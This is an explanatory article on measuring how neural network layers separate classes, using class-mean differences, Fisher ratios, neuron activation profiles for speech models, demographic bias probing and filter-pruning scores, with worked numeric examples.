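# Layer-wise separation of classes in neural network activations

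## Class averages, their differences and layer profiles

A neural network that classifies images passes each picture through a series of processing steps, called layers, and returns a label. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new ones. At the input, pictures of cats and dogs are thoroughly mixed, since two photographs often differ more in pose and background than in species. By the output, the two classes are separate. Research on layer-wise class separation is about where in the network this happens and how separate the classes are at each layer.

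In the basic method, a researcher runs many labelled pictures of cats and dogs through a trained network. At each layer, the researcher averages the activations for each animal and subtracts one average from the other. The parts of a layer with the largest differences respond most differently to the two animals, and a plot of the overall difference against depth gives a profile of the whole network. The same procedure works for speech, text or any other data that can be divided into classes.

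In *Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations*, Majhi (2026) measured how much cats and dogs overlapped in a 56-layer image network with a first layer and three stages. At the end of the first stage, the two groups still overlapped about as much as two random groups of the same pictures would. They first separated more than chance would predict at the second stage, and at the third their overlap was about half that of random groups. Studies of other networks, or with other measures, find the separation at different layers, partly because researchers differ in how they average, subtract and scale.

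### Layers, filters and feature maps

A small cat-versus-dog classifier in *Interpreting what ConvNets learn*, a chapter of Deep Learning with Python, takes a colour picture of 180 × 180 pixels as input. Its first layer has 32 filters. A filter is a small window of learned weights, here 3 × 3 positions, that slides across the picture to detect a pattern. At each position, the network multiplies the numbers under the window by the weights and adds up the products. A simple function then typically sets negative results to zero. The resulting number is called an activation, and it is large where the picture contains the filter's pattern. One filter in the first layer appeared to detect diagonal edges.

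The activations of one filter over all positions form its feature map. In the first layer each map measures 178 × 178, because a 3 × 3 window cannot be centred on the outermost pixels. The next layer applies its own filters to these maps, so its patterns combine earlier ones. The network has five such layers, with 32, 64, 128, 256 and 512 filters, and the maps shrink to 7 × 7 by the fifth. Deeper filters tend to respond to patterns that are closer to whole objects. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) found filters in the fourth layer of the network it studied that responded to dog faces or birds' legs.

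*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* points out that a layer of this kind gives a separate list of activations for every patch of a picture. To compare pictures, a researcher needs a single list for each one, called the activation vector, and there are two common ways to get it. One is to average each feature map over its positions, which leaves one number per filter, or 32 numbers at the first layer of the cat-versus-dog network and 512 at the fifth. The other is to keep every position and join the maps into one long list, which has 1,013,888 numbers at the first layer and 25,088 at the fifth.

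### Class means and the mean difference

Take one layer, and let $h_{i,c}$ be the activation vector of the $i$-th picture of class $c$. The class mean is the average of these vectors over the $N_c$ pictures of the class:

$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i=1}^{N_c} h_{i,c}$$

Liu, Shi and colleagues (2016), in *Towards Better Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, applied this formula to each neuron (a single unit of a network) separately and arranged the results in a table with a row for each neuron and a column for each class. The columns are class means, and reading along a row shows which classes activate that neuron.

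The mean difference is $d = \mu_{\text{cat}} - \mu_{\text{dog}}$. It has one entry per filter, positive where the filter responds more to cats and negative where it responds more to dogs. Sorting the filters by the absolute size of their entries gives a ranking. For the layer as a whole the usual summary is the Euclidean norm, the straight-line distance between the two class means in a space with $p$ dimensions, one for each entry:

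$$\|d\| = \sqrt{d_1^2 + d_2^2 + \dots + d_p^2}$$

Averaging helps because a single picture shows more than its class, such as a cat's black fur, the sofa it lies on and the direction it faces. Suppose one filter detects sofas. If cats and dogs lie on sofas equally often, the filter has the same average activation in both classes, so the difference is zero. If cats lie on sofas more often, the difference is not zero, and we can't tell from it alone whether the filter detects sofas or cats.

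In *Gradient-Adjusted Neuron Activation Profiles for Comprehensive Introspection of Convolutional Speech Recognition Models*, Krug and Stober (2020) took the idea of averaging from neuroscience, where researchers average recordings of many brain responses to the same event to cancel unrelated brain activity. A trained network gives the same activations every time it receives the same input, so averaging instead cancels variation in the data, such as differences between speakers who pronounce the same speech sound. Krug and Stober also subtracted the average over the whole data set, because some neurons are active whatever the input. This step doesn't change the difference between two class averages, because the same vector is subtracted from both.

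### What the average leaves out

A class mean does not measure how much activations vary within the class. For example, if a filter outputs 0 for half of the cat pictures, 2 for the other half, and 1 for every dog picture, both class means are 1 and their difference is zero, even though the filter's output is enough to classify every picture correctly.

Averaging also hides subgroups within a class. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) took CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and merged the classes in pairs, so that cats and ships, for example, shared a label. They then trained an 18-layer network on the five merged labels. By the end of training, the activations in the last layer formed five tight groups, but inside each group the two original classes still formed separate clusters. The mean for "cat and ship" therefore lies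 between the cats and the ships, possibly where no picture's activations lie. A clustering method recovered the original classes without their labels, and a simple classifier trained on the recovered labels reached more than 93% accuracy on the ten classes, about what the same kind of network achieves when it trains on all ten.

Averaging over a feature map also discards position, often intentionally. Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski (2022), in *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)*, argue that position only gets in the way of finding concepts, because an animal is the same animal at the top or the bottom of a picture. They also point out that an average cannot distinguish a strong response in one place from a faint response everywhere. On a 7 × 7 map, one activation of 4.9 among 48 zeros has an average of 0.1, and so does a map with 0.1 at all 49 positions. They therefore record the standard deviation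 over the map as well as the average. Deep networks often keep the largest value in each small region instead of the average, and *Image classification*, another chapter of *Deep Learning with Python*, gives a similar reason, that an average can dilute the evidence that a pattern is present.

Flattening the full maps into vectors avoids this problem but creates another. The same cat produces quite different activation vectors depending on whether it is on the left or right of the picture, and this difference counts as variation within the class.

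### Spread and the layer profile

To put scatter back into the description, one needs two more quantities. Let $\mu_G$ be the mean of all the data and $C$ the number of classes. The within-class spread is the average squared distance of the pictures from their own class mean, and the between-class spread is the average squared distance of the class means from $\mu_G$:

$$S_W = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c}\frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i}\|h_{i,c}-\mu_c\|^2 \qquad\qquad S_B = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c}\|\mu_c-\mu_G\|^2$$

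In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) studied how last-layer activations contract around their class means late in training. They measured the spread within and between classes with covariance matrices, which also show how the filters vary together. $S_W$ and $S_B$ are the sums of the diagonal entries of those matrices. When all classes have equally many pictures, the total spread around $\mu_G$ is $S_W + S_B$. With two such classes, $\mu_G$ lies halfway between the class means, so $S_B$ is $\|d\|^2/4$.

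The simplest separation score for two classes compares the squared distance between the means with the scatter around them:

$$R = \frac{\|d\|^2}{S_W}$$

Majhi calls it the Fisher ratio and reports that in the 56-layer network it rose from 0.5 at the first layer to 10 at the third stage. Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, use the same quantity upside down, as the "class-distance normalized variance":

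$$V = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{cat}}+\mathrm{Var}_{\text{dog}}}{2\,\|\mu_{\text{cat}}-\mu_{\text{dog}}\|^2} = \frac{1}{R}$$

Here $\mathrm{Var}$ is the average squared distance of one class's pictures from their mean. $V$ falls as the classes separate, so a reader comparing papers has to check the direction of each score. Both forms take little compute because the computation grows only in proportion to the length of the activation vector, an advantage that *Understanding and Improving Transfer Learning of Deep Models via Neural Collapse* (2022) mentions for wide layers. Scores for many classes at once start from the same two spreads.

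A layer profile is a plot of one such number, for example $\|d^{(\ell)}\|$ or $R^{(\ell)}$, at every layer $\ell$ from input to output. For example, in *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, Parker, Onal and colleagues (2023) froze a trained network, passed all the training images through it, and collected the activations after each layer they wanted to study. They used the full feature maps to calculate the class means, the overall mean and both kinds of spread separately for each layer.

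### Three filters and two layers

The choice of curve matters a lot, as an invented example shows. In a cat-versus-dog network, layer A and a later layer, B, have three filters each.

| | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Cat mean | (2.0, 1.0, 0.5) | (20, 8, 5) |
| Dog mean | (1.0, 1.0, 0.9) | (14, 8, 13) |
| Standard deviation of each filter within a class | 0.5 | 10 |
| Mean difference $d$ | (1.0, 0, −0.4) | (6, 0, −8) |
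| Norm $\|d\|$ | 1.08 | 10 |
| Within-class variance, summed over filters | 0.75 | 300 |
| Ratio $R$ | 1.55 | 0.33 |
| Filter with the largest difference | first | third |

In layer A, the squared norm is 1.0² + 0.4² = 1.16. Each of the three filters has a variance of 0.5² = 0.25, so the total variance is 0.75 and the ratio is 1.16 / 0.75, or about 1.55. In layer B, the squared norm is 36 + 64 = 100, the total variance is 3 × 100 = 300, and the ratio is about 0.33. The class means are about nine times as far apart in layer B, but the pictures scatter twenty times as widely. A researcher who plots the norm will therefore conclude that the network separates cats from dogs at layer B, even though the ratio shows better separation at layer A.

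The ratio gives the right result here for telling the animals apart. If the activations follow bell curves and the filters vary independently, assigning each picture to the nearer class mean gives the wrong animal about 14% of the time in layer A and about 31% in layer B.

In layer A, the first filter separates the class means most, by 2 standard deviations. In layer B, the third filter does, by 0.8. Scaling does not explain this change in ranking, because all the filters within a layer have the same standard deviation. The third filter of layer B is not a later version of the third filter of layer A, so each ranking applies only to its own layer, and the change does not mean that one detector has overtaken another.

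The norm is misleading in this example because the scale of a layer is largely arbitrary. Multiplying all of a layer's activations by ten and dividing the weights that the next layer applies to them by ten leaves the network's outputs unchanged. The norm of the mean difference becomes ten times as large, while $R$ stays the same. Single filters can be rescaled in the same way, but $R$ does not correct for this, since a filter with large activations dominates both its numerator and its denominator. Bäuerle and colleagues note that a peak of 1 in one unit may matter as much to later layers as a peak of 10 in another. They therefore divide each unit's activations by the largest absolute value it reaches on any input.

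Even when activations have the same scale at every layer, the norm of the difference between class means depends on the length of the activation vector, so the way feature maps are recorded can determine whether the layer profile rises or falls. Suppose the class means differ by 0.1 in every entry at every layer of the textbook network. If each filter's feature map is averaged to one number, the norm rises from 0.57 at the first layer to 2.26 at the fifth. If the feature maps are kept in full, it falls from about 101 to about 16.

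Dividing by the spread removes that effect, but $R$ is also lowered by filters that vary without separating the classes. The second filter of layer A has the same mean for cats and dogs, so it adds nothing to the numerator, but its variance counts in the denominator. Without it, $R$ would rise from 1.55 to 2.32, though the classes would be no easier to tell apart. *Quantifying the Variability Collapse of Neural Networks* (2023) notes more generally that a ratio of squared distances ignores the structure of the covariance matrix, which describes the directions in which the activations scatter. A layer with a few excellent cat detectors and hundreds of filters that respond to lighting and background can therefore have a low score.

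## Averaging activations over groups of inputs, from 2015

Some of the early work on class-specific activations dealt with speech, where the classes are phonemes, the units of sound that distinguish one word from another. The same phoneme sounds different depending on the speaker and the neighbouring sounds. Linguists sort phonemes by manner of articulation, which is how the mouth restricts the air (a burst for "t", a hiss for "s"), and by place of articulation, which is where the mouth restricts it. In *Exploring how deep neural networks form phonemic categories*, Nagamine, Seltzer and Mesgarani (2015) examined every layer of a network trained to recognise phonemes. Some nodes in the first hidden layer (the first layer after the input) responded selectively to particular manners and places, and this selectivity became more explicit in deeper layers.

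Nagamine and colleagues also found that nodes with the same preference responded to different examples of it. For example, if two nodes both prefer bursts, one might respond to some bursts and the other to the rest. Each node's average activation over all bursts is then lower than its response to the bursts it detects, and only the whole set of nodes covers the class. Nagamine and Mesgarani (2017) followed this up in *Understanding the Representation and Computation of Multilayer Perceptrons* by calculating the linear transform that the network effectively applies to each input.

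### A method from brain research

Neuroscientists had long used averages to deal with variable recordings. An electrode on the scalp picks up hundreds of sources of brain activity at once, which hide the response to any one event. *An Introduction to Event-Related Potentials and Their Neural Origins*, a chapter by the neuroscientist Steven Luck, explains the method with an example experiment. A person watches letters on a screen, 80% of them X and 20% O, and presses one button for X and another for O. The experimenters cut out the stretch of recording that follows each letter, line the stretches up at the moment the letter appeared, and average them point by point, separately for X and O. Activity unrelated to the letter largely cancels, leaving a curve called the event-related potential. The curve has a sequence of peaks, one of which is much larger for the rare O.

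The method depends on aligning the recordings in time. If the experimenters did not know when each letter appeared, the peaks would fall at different points and cancel along with everything else. The same problem arises with speech networks, because a phoneme can occur anywhere in a recording. *Neuroscience-Inspired Analysis and Visualization of Deep Neural Networks* (Krug, 2024) describes how this affected the first adaptation of the method to networks, which Krug and Stober published in 2017. They averaged activations over recordings of the same spoken word, aligning them at the time of the network's prediction, but the time between the sound and the prediction varied.

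Krug and Stober (2018), in *Introspection for convolutional automatic speech recognition*, instead lined up the recordings at the point that mattered most to the network's prediction. They applied this only to the input, a spectrogram, which shows how strong each frequency is at each moment.

### Neuron Activation Profiles

Later the same year, Krug, Knaebel and Stober (2018), in *Neuron Activation Profiles for Interpreting Convolutional Speech Recognition Models*, extended the averages to all layers. A profile is the average activation vector of a group $G$ at layer $\ell$, minus a baseline:

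$$\mathrm{NAP}_\ell(G) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i \in G} h_i^{(\ell)} - \bar{h}^{(\ell)}$$

The first term is the class mean from the previous section, and $\bar{h}^{(\ell)}$ is the average over all the data. A positive entry means the neuron is more active for this group than usual, and a negative entry means it is less active. The 2018 version avoided the timing problem by sorting each neuron's activations along the time axis. The result doesn't depend on when the sound occurred, but it also loses the order of the neuron's responses.

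Krug later preferred to use the average of the group averages as the baseline, because a very large group pulls the overall average towards its own. Suppose a neuron has an average activation of 2 over 900 recordings of one phoneme and 4 over 100 recordings of another. The overall average is 2.2, so the profiles are −0.2 and 1.8, and the neuron appears to respond only to the rarer phoneme. If both groups are weighted equally, the baseline is 3 and the profiles are −1 and 1.

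Whether subtracting the baseline affects a comparison of groups depends on the distance measure. In Krug's example with three groups and two neurons, the group averages are (1.0, 1.2), (2.0, 1.0) and (1.4, 2.0). Subtracting the baseline leaves the straight-line distances between them unchanged, but it greatly changes the cosine distances, which depend only on the vectors' directions from zero. Before the subtraction, all three vectors point roughly the same way, and their cosine distances lie between 0.004 and 0.121 on a scale from 0 to 2. Afterwards they point away from each other, and the distances lie between 1.29 and 1.69. Two studies can therefore use the same activations and groups but reach different conclusions about how distinct the groups are.

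The groups can differ from the classes the network was trained on. For example, a researcher can sort the inputs of a letter-predicting network by phoneme, or separate the inputs it classified correctly from those it got wrong. Groups may overlap or leave out part of the data. Leaving out dissimilar groups can make the differences between similar ones clearer, because the baseline is then computed only from the similar groups. Krug advises that the members of a group share something the network can detect. An average over pictures of all kinds of musical instruments would mostly cancel out the features of each kind.

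### Alignment and masking

In 2020 Krug and Stober went back to lining up the recordings and added information about which activations affect the prediction. Their gradient-adjusted profile takes four steps:

1. For each recording, compute the activations at every layer and their gradients. A gradient measures how much the output for the predicted letter would change if the activation changed slightly.
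2. In each layer, find the moment at which the activation multiplied by the absolute size of its gradient is largest, and crop the recording so that this moment is in the centre. Both factors are needed because a prediction can be very sensitive to a neuron that is not active.
3. Average the aligned activations over the group and subtract the average over all the data. Average the aligned gradients over the group too, but subtract nothing, because a gradient of zero means that the activation does not matter to the prediction.
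4. Rescale the averaged gradients to lie between 0 and 1 and multiply the profile by them, entry by entry.

In the form that Krug gives, with $g_G$ for the group's average absolute gradient and $\mu_G$ for its average activation, the result is:

$$m_G = \frac{g_G - \min g_G}{\max g_G - \min g_G} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{profile}(G) = m_G \odot \left(\mu_G - \bar{h}\right)$$

Here $\odot$ is entry-by-entry multiplication. The mask $m_G$ shrinks activations that are typical of the group but have little influence on the prediction.

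Masking complicates the measurement of class separation because each group has its own mask. If a neuron has a baseline of 1 and an average activation of 3 for each of two phonemes, both unmasked profiles have the value 2 at that neuron. With a mask of 1 for one phoneme and 0.2 for the other, the values become 2 and 0.4, even though the neuron responds equally to both. The distance between masked profiles therefore combines differences in how the layer responds to the groups with differences in how the prediction depends on the layer.

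At the input, the profile is a pattern of frequencies, so Krug and Stober could compare the averages with the known acoustics of speech. The vowels in "father" and "cat" both had a band of high intensity near 700 Hz, and a second band near 1,200 Hz for "father" and 1,900 Hz for "cat". For "t", intensity dropped suddenly at all frequencies. These patterns match the known acoustics, though the bands were wider than in a single recording, probably because speakers differ. The profile for the letter "a" looked most like the vowel in "cat", presumably the letter's most common pronunciation in the data. Deeper layers can't be checked by eye in this way because their neurons have no natural order.

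### Phonemes in an eleven-layer speech network

Krug and Stober used the profiles to test whether a network that predicts letters also learns phonemes. The network had 11 convolutional layers and was trained on LibriSpeech, which contains about 1,000 hours of audiobook recordings. LibriSpeech has no phoneme labels, so they got the labels from a separate model that converts spelling into pronunciation.

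At each layer they computed one profile per phoneme and grouped similar profiles into clusters, then did the same for letters. Their clustering method starts with every profile on its own and keeps merging the closest clusters until the distance between them exceeds a threshold. They tried five thresholds and rated each result with the silhouette score. For one profile, let $a$ be its average distance to the other profiles in its cluster and $b$ its average distance to those in the nearest other cluster:

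$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

The layer's score is the average of $s$ over all profiles. It approaches 1 when the clusters are tight and far apart, and is near 0 when the profiles are no closer to their own cluster than to the nearest other one.

The phoneme score fell from the input to layer 5 and peaked at layer 9, which suggests that phonemes did not become steadily more distinct with depth. In the deeper layers, phonemes scored better than letters at every threshold. But the clusters at layer 9 were large and mixed different kinds of phoneme. Groups that a phonetician would recognise appeared only from layer 10 on, where the score had dropped again.

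The score and the visible categories could disagree because the score measures how compact the clusters are, regardless of which phonemes are in them. The clusters are also made of averages, one per phoneme, so the score can't show whether recordings of one phoneme are separate from recordings of another. Suppose the profiles of four phonemes are all 10 units apart. Any division into two pairs gives $a = b = 10$ and a score of 0, although the four phonemes are distinct. If they then move into two pairs, with 1 unit between the phonemes in each pair and 10 units between the pairs, the score rises to 0.9, even though the phonemes within each pair are now harder to tell apart.

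Krug and Stober thought that the drop after layer 9 probably came from the width of the layers. *Analyzing and Visualizing Deep Neural Networks for Speech Recognition* (Krug, Ebrahimzadeh and colleagues, 2021) lists 256 filters for each of the first nine layers of this design and 2,048 for the tenth and eleventh. Vectors with more entries are further apart, but the score falls only if the distances also become more alike, because multiplying them all by the same factor leaves $s$ unchanged. Distances become more alike if many entries vary independently, since large and small differences then even out in the sum. In the simplest case, the relative variation of the squared distances shrinks with the square root of the number of entries, a factor of about 2.8 between 256 and 2,048. As $a$ and $b$ approach each other, the score approaches 0. Neurons in a real layer are not independent, so the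 actual effect is probably smaller, and the experiment did not measure it separately.

The finding that categories appear from layer 10 is based on inspecting the clusters by eye. Krug, Knaebel and Stober had reached the same result in 2018 with the earlier profiles, but they used the same network and data, so the agreement shows only that the result holds with both methods.

### A test with a known answer

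Krug, Ebrahimzadeh and colleagues then built networks in which they knew where to expect the phonemes. Krug reports that they used TIMIT, a smaller collection of 6,300 recordings in which phoneticians labeled every phoneme. They first trained a shallow network to predict phonemes, then kept its first five layers fixed while they trained new layers on top to predict letters. Phonemes should therefore be clearest at layer 5.

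The silhouette score could be used to identify layer 5 only at the two highest of four thresholds, where it rose strongly from layer 4 to layer 5 but fell in an ordinary letter network of the same design. At the lower thresholds there was no such rise. Averaged over all four thresholds, the score at layer 5 was 0.15 in the network with the fixed phoneme layers and 0.09 in the ordinary one. At the highest threshold, nearly all phonemes at this layer formed one big cluster. Krug interprets this as a sign that the layer represents individual phonemes well, spacing them evenly instead of grouping them into families, much like the four equidistant profiles above.

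In the ordinary network, letters scored higher than phonemes in all but the last two layers, and their score peaked at layer 5. But when Krug looked at the clusters there, only the letter "j" stood apart from the rest. Its average covered 160 moments of audio, the fewest of any letter, and an average over so few examples keeps more of their peculiarities. Phonemes had their lowest score at layer 5, yet their clusters there grouped similar sounds, with one for nasal sounds such as "n", one for bursts such as "p" and "k", and several for vowels. These groups had disappeared by the output layer.

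In the LibriSpeech network, the phoneme families had appeared only from layer 10. The two networks have nearly the same design but different training data, and the studies used different thresholds and sources of phoneme labels. The design of the network therefore does not determine the depth at which phonemes form families, or at least this method does not recover that depth reliably.

### Tables and maps of group averages

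A profile of a wide layer contains hundreds or thousands of numbers, and several tools help people read such profiles. CNNVis includes the table of class means that Liu, Shi and colleagues used in 2016. ActiVis, which Kahng and colleagues built at Facebook in 2017, works for text as well as images. Users can define any subset of the inputs and compare its average activations with those of other subsets or single examples. ChannelExplorer, from 2025, measures how much the active channels of different classes overlap. According to Krug, Summit summarises each picture by taking the largest value in each feature map instead of the average, and keeps only the most active 3% of maps.

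Tables become hard to read when a layer has thousands of neurons in arbitrary order. Brain researchers can colour a drawing of the head by voltage because electrodes have fixed places on the head. Krug and Stober (2019), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Networks for Speech Recognition with Learned Topographic Filter Maps*, tried to give neurons places too by arranging the filters of each layer in a grid (16 × 16 for layers with 256 filters) and changing the training so that neighbouring filters would become similar. They hoped each phoneme would activate one region of the grid. It didn't work well, as the features stayed scattered and "t" strongly activated many regions at once.

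In *Visualizing Deep Neural Networks with Topographic Activation Maps*, Krug, Ratul and colleagues (2022) arranged the neurons of a trained network on a flat map, without changing how the network was trained. They placed neurons with similar activity near each other, and position on the map has no other meaning. Each group of inputs gets its own copy of the map, coloured red where the group's profile is positive and blue where it is negative, so a viewer can quickly compare groups. In a convolutional layer, each filter is one point, coloured by its average over the feature map.

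Krug tested whether such maps can reveal wrong labels. In a set of clothing pictures, Krug labeled 90% of the T-shirts in the test data as "trousers", then split every class into pictures the network classified correctly and incorrectly, which made 20 groups. The map for the misclassified "trousers" looked like the map for correctly classified T-shirts, which exposed the false labels. The large share of false labels made this an easy case, and the test does not show how few a person could still spot.

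### Demographic groups in image models

Developers often build their own classifier on top of a network trained on a large, general collection of pictures. If the network's layers already separate people by race, age or gender, the new classifier can use that separation. Krug looked for such separation in VGG16, an image network trained on ImageNet, whose photographs are sorted mainly by the object they show. Krug tested it on pictures from FairFace, a set of face photographs labeled by race, age and gender, none of which VGG16 predicts.

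For comparison, Krug also averaged over groups of randomly chosen faces. Real groups deviated more from the overall average than random ones, and this difference was clearer in a late layer than in an early one. The two maps for gender were almost exact opposites, but with two groups and a baseline halfway between their averages, one profile is always the negative of the other, however small the difference. Only the strength of the colours is informative, and in the early layer it was about the same as for random groups.

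A network might process women and older people much like everyone else but process older women differently. In *Assessing Intersectional Bias in Representations of Pre-Trained Image Recognition Models*, Krug and Stober (2025) therefore combined seven categories of race, nine of age and two of gender into 126 groups. They used VGG16 and two newer ImageNet networks, ResNet50 and InceptionV3, and took at most 640 pictures per group so that the largest groups would not dominate. At selected layers, they computed a profile for each group and drew the maps. They also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the group from one layer's activations, and used the probes' accuracy to choose a layer of each network for closer study.

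Age made the largest difference in all three networks. The profiles changed gradually across age groups, and the youngest (0–2) and oldest (over 70) stood out most. The profiles of men and women differed mainly between the ages of 10 and 59, and in VGG16 the differences were small throughout. Race had a weaker and less consistent effect, and the networks responded similarly to faces labelled Latino Hispanic, White, Indian and Middle Eastern. Krug and Stober suspect, but did not test, that for age the networks detect wrinkles and the round faces of infants, and for gender they detect hair styles, make-up and beards.

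Part of the result for the oldest people may come from small samples. FairFace has only 842 training pictures of people over 70, or about 60 for each of the 14 groups, and the smallest group has 22. An average over 22 pictures has more than five times the random error of an average over 640, and random error alone makes a profile deviate from the baseline. The 2025 study, unlike the earlier test on VGG16, had no random groups of matching size to measure this effect. The gradual change across the other ages is harder to explain by chance, because random errors would not put neighbouring age groups in order.

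The probes provide weaker evidence than their accuracy on the training pictures suggests. In the middle layers of ResNet50 and InceptionV3, they assigned most training pictures to the correct group out of 126 but did poorly on new pictures. At the ResNet50 layer that Krug and Stober examined most closely, each picture has about 100,000 activations, and the probe learned from fewer than 15,000 pictures. With so many more activations than pictures, a linear classifier can fit almost any labels, even random ones. Krug and Stober conclude that the layers encode the groups, but not in a form that a linear classifier can use reliably. They expect a more complex classifier could do so.

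Krug and Stober call such encoded differences bias, but a difference between two profiles does not by itself mean that a group is treated unfairly. They point out that the desirable pattern depends on the use. Groups should have similar profiles in a network used for loan decisions, while a network used for medical advice that depends on age or sex is better if it can distinguish them. They also consider it risky if only some groups have similar profiles, because a classifier built on top may confuse those groups and apply to one what it learned from another.

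## Ranking filters by norm and removing them, from 2016

A layer can have hundreds of filters, and researchers often want to know which of them matter most for telling classes apart. They usually score each filter and sort the layer by score. Many of these scores are norms of the filter's weights, of its average response, or of the difference between its average responses to two classes. Only the last of these depends on the images' class labels.

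### Weights, responses and differences

Ranking by weights comes from pruning, which means removing filters from a trained network to make it smaller and faster. Li, Kadav and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Filters for Efficient ConvNets*, scored each filter by the sum of the absolute values of its weights, known as the L1 norm:

$$s_j = \sum_k |w_{j,k}|$$

Here $w_{j,k}$ is the $k$-th weight of filter $j$. They sorted the filters of a layer by this sum and removed those with the smallest values, along with their feature maps and the weights that the next layer applied to those maps. They reasoned that filters with small weights tend to produce weak activations. *An Experimental Study of the Impact of Pre-training on the Pruning* (2021) used the same procedure on a VGG16 network adapted to handwritten digits. Removing filters lowered accuracy fastest in the layers that had the most filters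 with large norms.

The weight norm is calculated without any pictures, so it can't show anything about classes. A filter that detects cats' ears and one that detects any edge get the same score if their weights are equally large. The scale of the weights is also partly arbitrary, like that of the activations, because the next layer's weights can compensate for a change in it. Many networks also use batch normalisation, which rescales each filter's output to a standard spread and so cancels the effect of the scale of the filter's weights.

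For a ranking by average response, the researcher runs $N$ pictures through the network and averages each filter's feature map $M_j$ position by position:

$$\bar M_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} M_j(x_i) \qquad\qquad a_j = \|\bar M_j\|$$

A large $a_j$ means that the filter is strongly active on these data. An edge detector will rank near the top for pictures of cats, dogs and furniture, because they all contain edges. Averaging over cat pictures only therefore doesn't produce a ranking of cat detectors.

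Subtracting the average maps of two classes removes what the classes share:

$$\delta_j = \|\bar M_j^{\,\text{cat}} - \bar M_j^{\,\text{dog}}\|$$

A large $\delta_j$ means that the filter responds differently to cats and dogs on average. The filter may still be unable to tell individual pictures apart, because $\delta_j$ leaves out the within-class spread, and later layers may not use the difference.

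In the following invented example, three filters have feature maps with only two positions, left and right, and the data contain equal numbers of cats and dogs.

| | Filter P | Filter Q | Filter R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute weights | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Average map for cats | (5, 5) | (2, 0) | (3, 3) |
| Average map for dogs | (5, 5) | (0, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Norm of the average response | 7.07 | 1.41 | 3.54 |
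| Norm of the difference between the maps | 0 | 2.83 | 1.41 |
| Difference after averaging over positions | 0 | 0 | 1 |

R has the largest weights, and P has the strongest average response. Q's response differs most between cats and dogs, but pruning by weights or by average response would remove Q first.

Comparing scores between layers causes further problems. In *Filter Pruning via Feature Discrimination in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), He, Qian and colleagues found that layer 5 of a VGG16 network trained on CIFAR-10 looked more dispensable than layer 6 by weight norm, but pruning layer 5 did more damage. When they pruned the whole network with a single weight-norm cut-off, accuracy was 90.56%. Accuracy was 93.12% when they first found the layers whose pruning changed the output little and used the weight norm only within those layers.

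### Position and the size of the map

Filter Q responds on the left of cat pictures and on the right of dog pictures. A filter applies the same weights everywhere, so this can only happen if the pictures differ in layout, for example because the cats mostly face left and the dogs right. If the researcher averages each map over its positions before subtracting, both classes have a value of 1 and the difference disappears. Keeping only the largest value in each map hides it too. Subtracting the full maps and then taking the norm preserves the difference.

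How much this matters depends on how useful layout is for recognising the class of a real picture. Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014), in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, tested this on a seven-layer network trained on ImageNet. They trained linear classifiers on the activations of each of the five convolutional layers to recognise 20 kinds of object in PASCAL, a collection with about 5,000 training pictures. They then removed the information about position, either by shuffling the positions differently for each picture or by keeping only the largest value of each feature map. The scores are mean average precision, which is 100 if each classifier ranks every picture that contains its object above every picture that does not.

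| Layer | Full maps | Shuffled positions | Largest value only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.1 | 15.1 | 25.4 |
| 2 | 45.3 | 32.9 | 40.1 |
| 3 | 50.7 | 41.0 | 54.1 |
| 4 | 54.5 | 45.2 | 57.0 |
| 5 | 65.6 | 59.5 | 62.5 |

Shuffling lowered the score by 40% at the first layer and by 9% at the fifth, so position carries information about the class mainly in early layers. Keeping only the largest values did little harm and even helped at layers 3 and 4, probably because a classifier with few training pictures learns more easily from the much shorter activation vectors this produces. Locating objects within a picture relied heavily on position, and without it the score on that task fell from 47.6 to 25.4.

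Full maps have a disadvantage of their own, because the norm for a single filter, like that for a whole layer, grows with the number of entries. If a filter's average maps for cats and dogs differ by 0.1 at every position, the norm is 17.8 in the first layer of the textbook network and 0.7 in the fifth. A list that combines filters from all layers would put the early ones on top only because their maps are larger. Dividing by the square root of the number of positions, $H \times W$, corrects this:

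$$\delta_j' = \frac{\|\bar M_j^{\,\text{cat}} - \bar M_j^{\,\text{dog}}\|}{\sqrt{HW}}$$

Both filters now score 0.1. The correction doesn't change the ranking within a layer, since all its maps have the same size. A sum of absolute values, like the score He and colleagues use for a filter's response to a picture, grows in proportion to $HW$, so it must be divided by $HW$ itself.

The corrected score is higher for differences that extend over the whole map. If the classes differ by 7 at only one position, the score is 1 on a 7 × 7 map but 0.04 on a 178 × 178 map.

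### Scores for responsiveness and for many classes

In their work on speech networks, Krug and Stober needed a ranking for neurons whose responses vary over time. A neuron's gradient-adjusted profile for a phoneme is a curve $G_n[i]$ over time steps $i$, and adding it up would let its positive and negative parts cancel. They therefore added up the absolute values and gave the result the sign of the plain sum:

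$$r_n = \mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_i G_n[i]\Big)\cdot\sum_i \big|G_n[i]\big|$$

A neuron with the profile (3, −2) scores +5. The sign is unreliable when the two parts are nearly equal in size, since (2.6, −2.5) scores +5.1 and (2.5, −2.6) scores −5.1, though the two neurons behave almost identically. Like the profile, the score compares one phoneme with the average of all the data, so a high value doesn't mean that the neuron separates this phoneme from any particular other phoneme.

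Krug and Stober took the five neurons with the largest absolute scores and searched for an input that would increase the activation of those with positive scores and decrease the activation of those with negative scores. In the second layer, the input for the vowel in "cat" had high intensity near 700 and 1,900 Hz, as in the average recordings. The input for "t" had several sudden drops in intensity. In deeper layers, the inputs became repetitive and did not look like speech. The top five neurons are not a random sample, and their scores are partly inflated by chance if the same recordings are used to rank and measure them.

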